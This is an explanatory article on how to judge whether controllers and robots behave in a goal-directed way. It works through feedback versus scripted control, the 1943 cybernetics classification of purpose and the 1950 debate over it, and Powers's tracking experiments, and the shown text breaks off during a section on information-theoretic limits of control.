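# Criteria for goal-directed behaviour in controllers and robots

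## Controllers, scripts and the question of goals

Goal-directed behaviour is, roughly, behaviour aimed at an outcome rather than behaviour that merely ends in one. Engineers and philosophers apply the term to machines as well as animals, but they disagree about what "aimed" means for a thermostat or a neural network. Some criteria concern what a machine does after something pushes it off course. An influential early example, from a 1943 classification of behaviour, ties purpose to negative feedback. Other criteria concern the machine's inner workings or the process that produced it. A machine can meet one criterion and fail another, so calling it goal-directed tells readers little unless the writer specifies the criterion.

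This section uses four machines as examples. A thermostat keeps a living room near 20 °C. A factory robot arm plays back a list of joint angles that an engineer recorded, which moves a part from a tray to a fixture. A wheeled device picks a random direction every second and drives that way. A second robot arm, instructed to put a can in a bin, runs a learned policy, which is a rule acquired through training that turns camera images into motor commands.

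Over a short period, the behaviour of these machines can look the same. Both arms pick something up and set it down in the right place. The wheeled device may happen to roll straight to its charging dock, as if it had been heading there. The thermostat's boiler comes on at six in the morning, as would a boiler on a timer. The replaying arm is also the ordinary case in industry. Parada (2026) notes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Google DeepMind's announcement of its current robot models, that most robots are still either pre-programmed for narrow, repetitive sequences or teleoperated (driven remotely by a person).

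*Autonomous Droplet Navigation via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a controller and a script behaved almost identically for part of a task. A learned policy steered a droplet along an L-shaped path, with a camera reporting the droplet's position. The motor commands from one successful run (404 steps over 20.2 seconds) were then replayed without camera feedback. Along the first straight segment, the replay stayed close to the original path because the droplet's motion there is nearly linear and prediction errors stay small. The replay stopped at the corner, whereas the original run had gone round it and reached the target.

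### One cycle of a thermostat

A thermostat is enough to introduce the control theory terms for what the camera contributed. Suppose it is set to 20 °C and the room is at 18.5 °C.

The room is the *plant*, the thing acted on. In other systems the plant is an arm or a vehicle. A *sensor*, here a thermometer, measures the quantity that matters and returns 18.5. The dial setting is the *reference value*, also called the set point. The *controller* is the part that turns measurements into actions, and it begins by taking the difference between the reference value $r$ and the measured value $y$. That difference is the *error*:

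$$e = r - y = 20 - 18.5 = 1.5\ ^\circ\mathrm{C}$$

A rule then determines the action. In a simple thermostat, the rule might be to switch the boiler on if the error is above 0.5, switch it off if the error is below −0.5, and otherwise leave it as it is. Engineers call such a rule a control law. The boiler and its radiators are the actuator, the part that acts on the plant. Boyd's Stanford lecture notes, *Feedback control systems*, define both terms this way. An error of 1.5 switches the boiler on. As the room warms, the thermometer reading rises and the error falls. Once the room passes 20.5 °C, the error drops below −0.5 and the boiler switches off. The room then cools and the cycle starts again. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

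Now someone opens a window. The cold air is a *disturbance*, an outside influence that would move the controlled variable if nothing opposed it. The thermostat doesn't need a sensor on the window, because the falling temperature increases the error, which turns the boiler on.

The thermostat's action changes the temperature, which changes the measurement, which changes the next action. This is *closed-loop control*. "Feedback" here means negative feedback, which reduces the error. (If the thermostat is wired backwards, so that a cold room shuts the boiler off, there is still a loop, but the error grows. This is called positive feedback.) In *open-loop control*, the results of actions do not alter later actions. An example is a timer that runs the boiler from six to eight every morning. The timer and the thermostat may leave the house equally warm on a mild morning, but on a freezing one the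 timer still stops the boiler at eight. *Scripted behaviour* is a sequence of actions fixed in advance and run open-loop, like the timer's.

The robotics version of the contrast shows why the difference can stay hidden. A planner works out in advance a path $\bar{x}(t)$ for the robot and the inputs $\bar{u}(t)$ that ought to produce it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) compares two ways to carry out such a plan. Open-loop playback sends the planned inputs and nothing else. A tracking controller measures the robot's actual state $x(t)$ and adds a correction:

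$$u(t) = \bar{u}(t) - K(t)\,\bigl(x(t) - \bar{x}(t)\bigr)$$

Here $K(t)$ is a table of gains, numbers that set how strongly the controller corrects each kind of deviation. While the robot is on the planned path, the bracket equals zero and the two methods send identical commands. The commands differ only when a disturbance, a measurement error or a flaw in the planner's model moves the robot off the path. After a large push, the robot may recover slowly, settle into some unintended motion or fail altogether, even with the correction. A robot that does not recover from a large push may therefore still have been running closed-loop.

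Most real machines mix the two arrangements. *Physical AI* (2026) calls the distinction a design spectrum rather than a dichotomy. In a typical replaying arm, for example, feedback in the motors holds each joint at its recorded angle, so the elbow resists a nudge, but no sensor measures where the part is. The arm is therefore closed-loop with respect to its joint angles and open-loop with respect to the part. If someone moves the tray ten centimetres, the arm still moves accurately to its recorded position and misses the part.

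Control loops can also be nested. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a quadrotor drone in which a planner produces a new trajectory about ten times a second and a flight controller tracks it at around 200 times a second. The planner's output serves as the flight controller's reference, so no person sets that reference by hand. This will matter for the question of where a goal comes from.

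### What a learned policy is

A policy is a rule from observations, and sometimes memory, to actions. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses the word as another name for a feedback controller, a function that takes the current state or measurement, possibly with a reference signal, and returns an input for the plant. By that definition, the thermostat's simple rule is a policy. A learned policy has the same form, but training sets its internal numbers, often billions of them, instead of an engineer writing the rule. One way to train it is imitation. People perform the task, usually by teleoperating the robot, and each recording yields pairs of observation and action. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, an algorithm adjusts the policy until it gives roughly the action that the person took for each recorded observation.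 The algorithm measures only how closely the policy matches the demonstrator, not whether it succeeds at the task. In reinforcement learning, a designer instead specifies a reward $r_t$ for each moment, the policy makes many attempts on a robot or in simulation, and training raises the expected total reward. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, writes this total as $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where a discount $\gamma$ below one makes later rewards count for less. Developers often combine the two methods. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes RECAP, a procedure that learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions together. Its developers applied it to laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly, and on the hardest of these tasks it more than doubled throughput and cut the failure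 rate roughly in half.

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers build a VLA by taking a model pretrained on images and text from the web and training it further to output robot actions. Kadam and Parsa describe a typical VLA for handling objects as taking in camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot's sensing of its own body, such as joint angles and gripper opening. It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before querying the model again. Each chunk is a small script, with fresh observations arriving between chunks. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) describes the cycle for RT-2, the 2023 Google model that gave the class its name. The model receives a camera image of a Coke can and some framed photographs, with a prompt for the action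 the robot should take to "move coke can to Taylor Swift". It returns eight numbers, seven of which give the gripper's target position, its angle and how far to open it. The arm moves a few inches, the model gets the same prompt with a new image, and after perhaps dozens of rounds the can stands beside the right photograph. Google's staff recorded the robot data used to train the model, more than 130,000 teleoperated performances, on 13 robots over 17 months. Some current systems work differently. In October and November 2026, Google introduced general-purpose Gemini models that control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code.

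### Three questions about goals

People who ask whether such a machine has a goal may be asking whether its behaviour is directed at an end, whether it represents that end, or whether the end is its own. Evidence about one of these questions often has no bearing on the others.

Whether a machine's behaviour is goal-directed is a question about what the machine does, especially when circumstances vary. Heylighen and Joslyn's *Goal-directedness*, an entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, defines goal-directedness in its simplest form as the suppression of deviations from a fixed goal state. Heylighen and Joslyn recognise that this definition is too broad, since a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push. They therefore add that a goal-directed system must intervene actively to reach and hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium,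 which excludes the marble because it rolls back without doing any work. An observer can apply most of this test from outside by disturbing the machine and timing its response.

Representation concerns whether some part of the system stands for the goal, as the position of a thermostat's dial stands for 20 °C. Purpose once seemed to require a future state to act on the present, and Heylighen and Joslyn credit cybernetics with removing this mystery. A dial setting exists in the present, so it can have effects in the present. But regulation does not obviously need a dial. A float valve in a cistern lets water in when the level is low and shuts it off when the level is high, and the length and angle of an arm determine the shut-off level. One can describe the arm as a representation of the correct level or just as a piece of metal of a certain length. A system can also represent a goal without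 regulating anything. If the wire between thermostat and boiler is cut, the dial still reads 20 °C while the room goes cold. In a VLA, the instruction can be read in the input. It is much harder to find out whether training has also produced something inside the network that functions as a reference value, and neither the policy's form nor the way it was trained settles the matter.

Another question is whose goal a thermostat pursues, since the householder chose 20 °C and the manufacturer designed the device to hold whatever temperature is set. Heylighen and Joslyn distinguish thermostats and automatic pilots from organisms on this basis, because designers construct the primary goals of these devices while an organism pursues its own. Yet they also hold that natural selection built the goal of survival into living things, so an outside origin cannot be the whole difference. They add that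 an organism's activity maintains the organism, while an artificial system's activity produces something other than itself. Gammelli and colleagues define robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive the environment and pursue objectives without direct external guidance. This definition concerns guidance while the robot runs and leaves open who supplied the objectives. In Google DeepMind's system, as Parada describes it, a person gives an instruction and a separate reasoning model works out the steps, hands them to the VLA and tracks progress. It is not obvious whether "the robot's goal" refers to the person's instruction or to the steps the system worked out.

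Because the criteria address different sets of these questions, two of them can disagree about the same machine even when both are applied correctly. For example, the replaying arm's motors push back when someone pushes its elbow, but nothing compensates when someone moves its tray. The engineer, however, recorded those angles because a part has to reach a fixture. Criteria based on different facts from this list may give different answers. These facts are harder to establish for the learned policy, because nobody wrote its rule in a form that an engineer can read, and its demonstrations may have taught it to correct errors, to reproduce motions, or to do some of each.

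## Negative feedback as the mark of purpose

On one view, a machine's behaviour is aimed at a goal if the machine acts on its error, the gap between its current state and the intended one. The best-known statement of this view is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that reduces error of this kind. The 1943 essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

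### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues classify behaviour by an object's output (the changes it produces in its surroundings), its input (outside events that change the object) and the relation between the two. They deliberately leave out internal structure so that one scheme can cover a torpedo, a cat and a person.

The scheme first classifies behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and passive when the energy comes from outside. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which steers using energy that stays in the air around it. A battery-powered robot is active because it carries the energy that moves it.

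Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and purposeless otherwise. A goal is a final condition in which the object has a "definite correlation", in time or space, with another object or event.

Rosenblueth and colleagues divide purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal alter the action while it is under way. They call behaviour with this feedback teleological. A snake's strike at a frog belongs to the non-feedback class because it is too fast for nerve impulses to travel from eye to brain to muscle and change the movement. A machine set to hit a lamp but not sensitive to light similarly cannot use signals from the lamp to correct its movement.

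Feedback behaviour can be predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba is non-predictive because it only follows the source it reacts to. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction because the cat extrapolates one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. A thermostat that switches in response to the present error is non-predictive, like the amoeba.

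Rosenblueth and colleagues reject the view that all machines are purposeful. They judge each machine by its own performance, not by what its maker or user wants. Their plainest counterexample is the roulette wheel, which its makers design to be purposeless. A clock has a designer with a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not tend towards any final condition. (Their table labels the whole purposeless class "random", which suits the wheel much better than the clock.) A gun may serve a definite purpose, but a user can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to its performance. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, is "intrinsically purposeful".

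The feedback class also had a use in physiology, because it linked purpose to a particular way of failing. Suppose a machine measures its error $e_n$ at each step and then moves back by $k$ times that amount. The next error is

$$e_{n+1} = (1-k)\,e_n$$

With $k = 0.5$, an error of 10 cm shrinks to 5 cm and then to 2.5 cm. With $k = 2.5$, it becomes −15 cm, then 22.5 cm, then −33.75 cm, and the machine swings ever more widely around its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-following machine that misses its target in this way, and compare it with patients who have disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more until the water spills. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a dissertation on purpose in living things, retells Wiener's account of how the comparison arose.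 Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients overshot and oscillated like a badly tuned machine, and Rosenblueth at once named purpose tremor. Rosenblueth and colleagues then suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls the feedback in purposeful movement. They offered this as an analogy, but it gave neurophysiologists something to investigate.

### Where the 1943 text pulls two ways

By the 1943 definition, whether behaviour is purposeful depends on how someone may interpret it, yet Rosenblueth and colleagues also call the torpedo's purposefulness intrinsic. If purposefulness is a matter of interpretation, a clock is purposeful for anyone who chooses to see twelve o'clock as its aim. If it depends instead on the mechanism, an observer should look inside the torpedo, which their method rules out.

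Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that their definition of purposeful behaviour is vague, even "operationally largely meaningless", but defend the concept of purpose by appeal to voluntary action. They consider the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact, not an arbitrary interpretation, because someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses that purpose and the muscles follow. This is a reason to believe that people have purposes, but it rests on a person's awareness of acting voluntarily, so it does not help an observer decide which machines have them. On a more charitable reading, behaviour "may be interpreted" as purposeful when some observable pattern justifies the interpretation. The definition would then need a rule for which patterns do so, and negative feedback is the obvious candidate.

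At one point, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" seems to make negative feedback a requirement for purpose. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, since signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. But it also lists a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback. Nahas attributes the conflict to two uses of the word "feedback": a signal from the frog sets off the strike, whereas in teleological behaviour such signals keep adjusting the movement. That is probably what was meant, but the claim still conflicts with the paper's own definition of negative feedback as control by the current margin of error, which restrains output that would otherwise overshoot. A signal that only starts a movement does not restrain it, so it is not negative feedback in this sense.

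Another solution is to observe the behaviour for longer. A snake that misses and strikes again may have corrected its aim between strikes, in which case each strike is open-loop but the hunt is closed-loop. The action chunks of a vision-language-action model have the same structure. The classification therefore depends on how long a stretch the observer treats as one piece of behaviour.

The machine that cannot detect its lamp is harder to classify. Rosenblueth and colleagues use it to illustrate purposeful behaviour without feedback. But it is much like a gun clamped in position and trained on the same lamp, and the gun is one of their examples of a machine with no intrinsic purpose. The replaying arm raises the same difficulty, because no signal from the part or the fixture affects its motion. In all three cases, only the person who did the aiming connects the motion with a goal. The criterion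 is more consistent without the non-feedback class, so that only error-controlled behaviour counts as goal-directed.

### Taylor's objections and the 1950 exchange

In the October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science, Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, criticized the essay, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied, and Taylor answered their reply.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pays close attention to the definitions. If behaviour is any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, then a perfectly still object with other things moving around it is behaving. He also observes that the 1943 essay never defines "correlation", so he takes the word in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. This looks like a quibble, but it matters for the clock, one of two counterexamples that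 Nahas reports from the critique. In steps, the argument is:

1. Behaviour is purposeful if someone may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object is correlated with another object or event.
2. Any mutual relationship in time or space counts as a correlation.
3. A clock that breaks down at midnight on 1 January reaches a final condition that coincides with the start of the year.
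4. The clock has therefore become purposeful by breaking.

The other counterexample is a roulette wheel with an added weight that makes it tend to stop in one place. The 1943 essay uses both machines as examples of purposelessness. The argument succeeds against the definition as written, because the phrase "may be interpreted" puts no limit on the interpreter. It does not work against a stricter criterion that requires control by error, since a clock does not correct itself towards midnight on 1 January.

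Taylor also argues that the account leaves out behaviour that clearly has a purpose:

1. If purposeful behaviour requires feedback, signals from the goal must direct it.
2. Something that does not exist cannot send signals.
3. The knights who seek the Holy Grail act with a purpose, whether or not there is a Grail.
4. Some purposeful behaviour therefore goes on without signals from its goal.

Goals that lie in the future raise the same problem. A growing organism receives no signals from its own adult form. Taylor argues that even the torpedo is aimed at destroying the ship, not at the ship itself. This example exposes a shift in the 1943 essay, which defines a goal as a final condition but then treats it as an object that gives off signals. A ship can give off sound or heat, but a collision that has not happened yet cannot.

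In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener accept his conclusion about the roulette wheel. Nahas notes that they revise their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, with the weighted wheel and the compass needle as examples. The revision makes the scheme consistent, but it also makes purpose very common. A compass needle swings back to north after a push without supplying any energy, much as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Heylighen and Joslyn's requirement of active intervention excludes the marble. Under the revised classification, "purposeful" no longer distinguishes a homing torpedo from a marble, and only the narrower feedback class can distinguish them.

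In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener argue mainly that purpose must be recognisable from the nature of the act, without studying the actor's structure or speculating about it. They imagine a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down, and ask what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a human being drives the car or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it. Either way, the man has the same reason to expect the car to turn when he turns. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses another of their cases, a weapon whose organisation directs it at innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intention. If that is possible, a machine's goal in Rosenblueth and Wiener's sense cannot simply be its designer's goal.

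In his rejoinder, Taylor grants that the reply removes some of the difficulties, and he accepts the complaint that he had never given his own account of purpose. He now offers one based on desire and belief, both of which can be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had not thought about it. Taylor adds that an agent does not need to watch his own behaviour to know his purpose, which counts against treating the observable act as the only evidence. He also maintains the objection from his first paper that it is hard to identify the goal of an inanimate thing's behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

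The two sides are partly answering different questions. The pursuing car example is a good reason to describe the two kinds of driver alike when the question is whether the behaviour is directed at an end. Taylor asks what makes that end the agent's purpose, and his answer requires something that represents the end. His account handles the Grail easily, since the knights can want it and believe in it whether or not it exists. It is much less useful for thermostats, unless a thermometer reading counts as a "belief". However, his complaint about picking out goals applies to the feedback criterion even when the question is only whether behaviour is directed at an end.

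### Missing objects and multiple goals

Others saw the problem of the absent goal before Taylor did. Nahas finds a more everyday example in a 1918 paper by the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, in which someone looking for a pin is not looking for any particular pin and can keep looking when there is no pin to find. In 1917 Perry had also discussed the thermostat as a possible case of purpose, so both the proposal and one of its main difficulties are older than cybernetics.

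Israel Scheffler, another philosopher, turned the difficulty into a dilemma for any theory that infers goals from behaviour. His example, as Tugby presents it, is a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. If the theory ties the goal to an object that sends signals, or to an outcome that the behaviour reaches, then a cat at an empty hole has no goal. If the theory drops that requirement, it has to explain why the cat's goal is a mouse and not a bird, because the crouch fits either one. Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals". It also affects the machine that overshoots its lamp by more on every swing. The machine never reaches the lamp, so its outcomes do not show whether the lamp was its goal or whether it had a goal.

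A defender can answer that goals depend on what a system *would* do. The cat would have pounced if a mouse had come out, and an experimenter can test this by releasing one. Tugby traces the suggestion to Andrew Woodfield, who made it in 1976. It works well for the empty hole but less well for the bird, because many cats would pounce on that too, in which case the evidence supports "small prey" as the goal rather than either of the original candidates. Tugby also argues that the most obvious ways of stating the idea precisely either meet counterexamples or become vacuous. The vacuity could arise if the test allows any circumstances, since a falling stone would catch a mouse if one were underneath it. Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and Ernest Nagel in 1961 had already proposed versions of the theory with added conditions on the mechanism or on the range of circumstances.

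The other defence places the goal inside the machine, as its reference value. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C, but the night is so cold that the boiler cannot heat the living room above 17 °C. The error stays at 3 °C or more, so the boiler stays on. The thermostat needs signals only from the plant, so it doesn't matter that no room at 20 °C exists to send one. The first premise of Taylor's second argument therefore fails, since a system can run on feedback without receiving anything from its goal. The overshooting machine is no longer a puzzle either, because its reference value is the same whether or not the machine ever reaches it.

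This defence conflicts with Rosenblueth and Wiener's aim of making purpose recognisable from the act alone, because a reference value is a fact about the machine's internal organisation. An observer can sometimes infer the value by finding the point at which correction stops, but must first establish from outside that there is a feedback loop, a problem that William Wimsatt examined in 1971.

The defence also does not fit every search. A thermostat's error has a size and a sign, and the controller can use the sign to determine which way to act. A robot arm looking for a can on an empty table may hold the reference "can in view" and measure "no can in view" a thousand times in a row. The mismatch keeps the arm searching but does not indicate where to look next. The same is true of the hunt for the pin and much of the quest for the Grail. The margin of error controls such searches only in the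 sense that success would end them.

Multiple goals survive the move inside. Suppose a torpedo steers by comparing the loudness of sound at a left and a right microphone, $s_L$ and $s_R$. Its reference value is zero and its error is

$$e = 0 - (s_L - s_R)$$

When the left side is louder, the error is negative and the rudder turns the torpedo left until the two sides match. A ship on the left causes this turn, and so does a decoy that plays engine noise. One can describe the torpedo as directed at the ship, at the loudest thing in the water, or at equal loudness in its two microphones. A decoy trial is evidence against the ship as the goal of the steering, because the torpedo follows the noise. The case is even weaker for Taylor's candidate, the destruction of the ship, because nothing in the loop measures damage. The navy that fired the torpedo would still call the ship its target and the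 decoy a mistake. Hans Jonas later objected more generally that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with having one. The loop explains why the torpedo turns left and when it will stop turning equally well whether the goal is the noise source or the balance between the microphones, so anyone who calls one of them *the* goal needs a reason beyond the presence of feedback.

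## How feedback differs from a script and from chance

An observer must show that a feedback loop exists before identifying its goal. One can use a simple model of a heated room to calculate how a script, a feedback controller and a random process each respond to a disturbance.

### One room, several heaters

Let $T$ be the temperature of a room in °C. In each time step, the room moves a tenth of the way towards the outside temperature $T_{\text{out}}$, and a heater adds $u$ degrees:

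$$T_{\text{next}} = T + 0.1\,(T_{\text{out}} - T) + u$$

The target is 20 °C and it is 10 °C outside. At 20 °C the room loses 1 degree per step, so a script that sets $u = 1$ at every step holds it there. If someone airs the room and the temperature drops to 15 °C, it still recovers, because a cooler room loses less heat. The gap to the target shrinks by a tenth at each step. The heater's rule does not contribute to this recovery, which resembles a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl.

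Now the outside temperature falls to 0 °C. At 20 °C the room loses 2 degrees per step, and the script still supplies 1. The room temperature falls to 19, 18.1 and then 17.3 °C, and eventually settles at 10 °C, where the loss is again 1 degree per step.

A feedback rule adds a correction in proportion to the error:

$$u = 1 + 0.5\,(20 - T)$$

While the room is at 20 °C, this rule and the script give identical outputs. After the cold arrives, the temperature falls to 19, 18.6 and then 18.4 °C, and settles at about 18.3 °C. It stays below 20 °C because the heater adds more than 1 degree per step only while there is an error. Replacing 0.5 with a larger multiplier $K$ reduces the remaining error, which is $1/(0.1 + K)$ degrees, but above $K = 1.9$ the temperature swings more and more widely, like the machine that overshot its lamp.

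Engineers remove the remaining error with an *integral term*, which responds to accumulated error. Let $s$ be the sum of all past errors, and let the heater follow

$$u = 1 + 0.5\,(20 - T) + 0.1\,s$$

The room temperature can settle only when $s$ stops changing, which requires zero error. In the cold, the temperature dips to about 18.5 °C, comes within half a degree of the target by the ninth step, and returns to 20 °C. By then $s$ has reached 10 and the heater is adding 2 degrees per step. Someone who starts watching then sees the same constant output that a script of $u = 2$ would produce.

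A broken thermometer turns the feedback controller into a script. If the thermometer jams at 20 under the simple feedback rule, without the integral term, the error is always zero, so $u$ is always 1 and the room falls to 10 °C when it is 0 °C outside. If it jams at 18 instead, $u$ is always 2, which overheats the room to 30 °C when it is 10 °C outside but gives exactly 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside. The formula and the wire to the heater are unchanged, but the heater's effect on the room no longer affects its later output. With the integral term, a thermometer jammed at 18 makes the output climb by 0.2 at every step until the boiler reaches its limit. This is still open-loop, since the climb is the same whatever happens in the room.

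Chance can also produce the right average. If a coin toss sets $u$ to 0 or 2 at each step, the room averages 20 °C when it is 10 °C outside, and typically strays about 2.3 degrees from that average. In the cold, the average drops to 10 °C, as it does under the script. But if the coin toss instead adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from the output of the simple feedback rule, the room in the cold averages 18.3 °C, with a typical deviation of 1.1 degrees. The randomness makes the temperature less steady, but the feedback still corrects it.

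| Heater rule | Room when it is 10 °C outside | Room when it is 0 °C outside |
|---|---|---|
| Script, $u = 1$ | 20 | 10 |
| Coin toss between 0 and 2 | 20 on average | 10 on average |
| Simple feedback | 20 | 18.3 |
| Simple feedback, thermometer jammed at 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Simple feedback with a random part | 20 on average | 18.3 on average |
| Feedback with an integral term | 20 | 20 |

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

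The table suggests a procedure for an observer who cannot read the heater's rule. William T. Powers, a physicist and engineer who applied control theory to psychology, developed such a procedure and called it the test for the controlled quantity. Powers (1978) used it on people in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, but it works equally well on a heater.

The observer guesses that the room's temperature is the controlled variable and calculates what a disturbance would do if nothing opposed it. With the heater's output unchanged, a 10-degree drop outside would cool the room by 10 degrees. Under the simple feedback rule, the room cools by only about 1.7 degrees, so something is cancelling five sixths of the disturbance. The observer then breaks the suspected loop by giving the controller a fixed reading in place of the thermometer's. If the same cold spell now cools the room by the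 full 10 degrees, the loop through that thermometer was responsible.

The observer also has to watch for more than one step to detect any control. In the first step after the cold arrives, the room's temperature drops by 1 degree under both the script and the feedback rules, because no controller has yet received a changed reading.

Powers expresses the strength of the opposition as the loop gain $G$, the effect of a change after one trip round the loop. In the room, an extra degree of warmth lowers $u$ by 0.5, and a lasting reduction of 0.5 in $u$ would cool the room by 5 degrees, so $G = -5$. A disturbance that would move the variable by $D$ without control then moves it by

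$$\frac{D}{1 - G} = \frac{10}{6} \approx 1.7$$

With no feedback, $G$ is zero and the disturbance has its full effect. For a thermostat wired backwards, $G$ is positive.

A different heater shows why the last part of the test matters. Suppose the heater has no indoor thermometer and sets its output from an outdoor one, using $u = 0.1\,(20 - T_{\text{out}})$. This rule supplies 1 degree per step when it is 10 °C outside and 2 when it is 0 °C, so the room stays at 20 °C. The control is open-loop, because nothing the heater does to the room affects the outdoor thermometer, but an observer who compared only expected and observed changes would conclude that the temperature is under feedback control. A second kind of disturbance would reveal the mistake. If guests add half a degree per step, the room warms by 5 degrees under the outdoor rule but only by about 0.8 under simple feedback.

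A feedback loop holds steady the quantity it measures. If the indoor thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, the integral controller brings the *reading* to 20 °C and leaves the room at 18 °C. The loop's outputs, however, have to vary. Cziko's example in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* is a car's cruise control. It holds the measured speed steady, so one can predict how long a journey will take but not how much fuel the car will use.

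Cziko also applies the test to a man he calls Mr. Smith, who is walking down a street. Mr. Smith is moving his legs, wearing out his shoes and perhaps going to buy a newspaper. To test the newspaper guess, someone tells him that the corner shop has sold out but a vending machine in the other direction still has some. The guess gains support if he turns round and loses it if he walks on. Offering him a lift would test whether he is out for exercise. These trials are weaker than those in the room example because other guesses can explain the same response. For example, a man who declines a lift may distrust the driver. There is also no figure for how far Mr. Smith would be expected to move if he had no goal.

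### The tracking experiments

Powers's six experiments avoid both problems by giving the person a task with known equations. A practised subject sat at a screen and held a stick pivoted near the elbow. A short bar of light, the cursor, could move up and down over a fixed grid of dots. Sixty times a second, a computer added the stick's position to a slowly changing random number, the disturbance, and displayed the sum as the cursor's position. The subject could detect the disturbance only through the cursor. A typical run lasted a minute. Powers used a new random pattern for every run because a critic had suggested that subjects were memorising the regular waves of his earlier trials.

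In the first experiment, the task was to keep the cursor level with the middle row of dots. The cursor's root-mean-square deviation from that row was about 2 per cent of full scale, and the stick's movement nearly mirrored the disturbance. Powers estimated a loop gain with a magnitude of at least 30, compared with 5 for the heated room. A gain of −30 leaves about 3 per cent of a disturbance uncancelled.

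Feedback can mislead an observer who infers causes from correlations. In these experiments, the stick's position typically had a correlation above 0.99 with the disturbance. The cursor normally had a correlation below 0.1 with either the stick or the disturbance, although the disturbance could affect the subject only through the cursor. Good control causes this pattern because it leaves the cursor with only small, irregular movements. An analyst who discarded variables with low correlations would therefore discard the one the subject was controlling.

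The next two experiments changed the reference value. In the first, subjects held the cursor steady at a position they chose, as accurately as before. In the second, they made it move in a slow rhythm. Without a disturbance, the stick moved in the same rhythm as the cursor, so a recording of the stick would have looked like a script for that rhythm. Once the disturbance began, the stick's movement became irregular, but the cursor kept its rhythm. Powers judged this result by eye, a method he considered too subjective for serious work.

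In the fourth experiment, the computer changed how strongly the stick affected the cursor, so that a movement near the middle of the screen had a third of the effect it had at the edges. Tracking error stayed at about 2 per cent, and most subjects noticed nothing. Their stick movements followed the curve now needed to cancel the disturbance. Powers concluded that a regular relation between stimulus and response may describe the surroundings rather than the organism. For example, a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head turns its head to follow a bug. The geometry of keeping the image still on the retina makes the head match the bug's movement precisely, so the match reveals little about the bird's nervous system.

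The fifth experiment applied the test itself. The screen now showed four cursors, each with its own disturbance. The stick moved all four by the same amount, but two in the opposite direction to the others. Each subject chose one cursor to hold still. Powers then calculated a stability factor for each cursor by comparing how much it varied with how much it would have varied if stick and disturbance had been unrelated. A factor of zero means no control, and a negative factor means that behaviour steadies the cursor. Controlled cursors typically scored between −4 and −9. Uncontrolled ones scored between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to zero in ten-minute runs. Covering the chosen cursor with cardboard ended the control, and covering the others made no difference.

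In the last experiment, subjects held some other aspect of the display constant, such as the difference in height between two cursors. Powers counted 16 such aspects, and a subject with a single stick could control only one at a time. Two cursors might wander up and down together while the gap between them stayed fixed. A test of individual cursors would find no control, because the test only covers variables the experimenter has thought of.

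Powers does not report how many people took part, and he describes typical results for practised subjects rather than a full set of data. That is a poor basis for claims about people in general, or for his claim that only a control model can explain such results. These gaps matter less to whether the subjects were using feedback, because the unpredictable disturbances and the cardboard strip make it very unlikely that they were repeating a memorised sequence of movements.

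### How much a measurement can add

In the room and the tracking task, feedback does better than a script. Information theory sets a limit on how much better it can do, stated in terms of *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A switch that is equally likely to be on or off has one bit of entropy, and one that is certainly off has none. A controller that brings a system from many possible starting states to a few final ones reduces the system's entropy.

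Let $X$ be the state before a control action and $C$ the action. The mutual information $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits that the action carries about the state. It is zero for a script and also for a coin toss, because neither depends on the state. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

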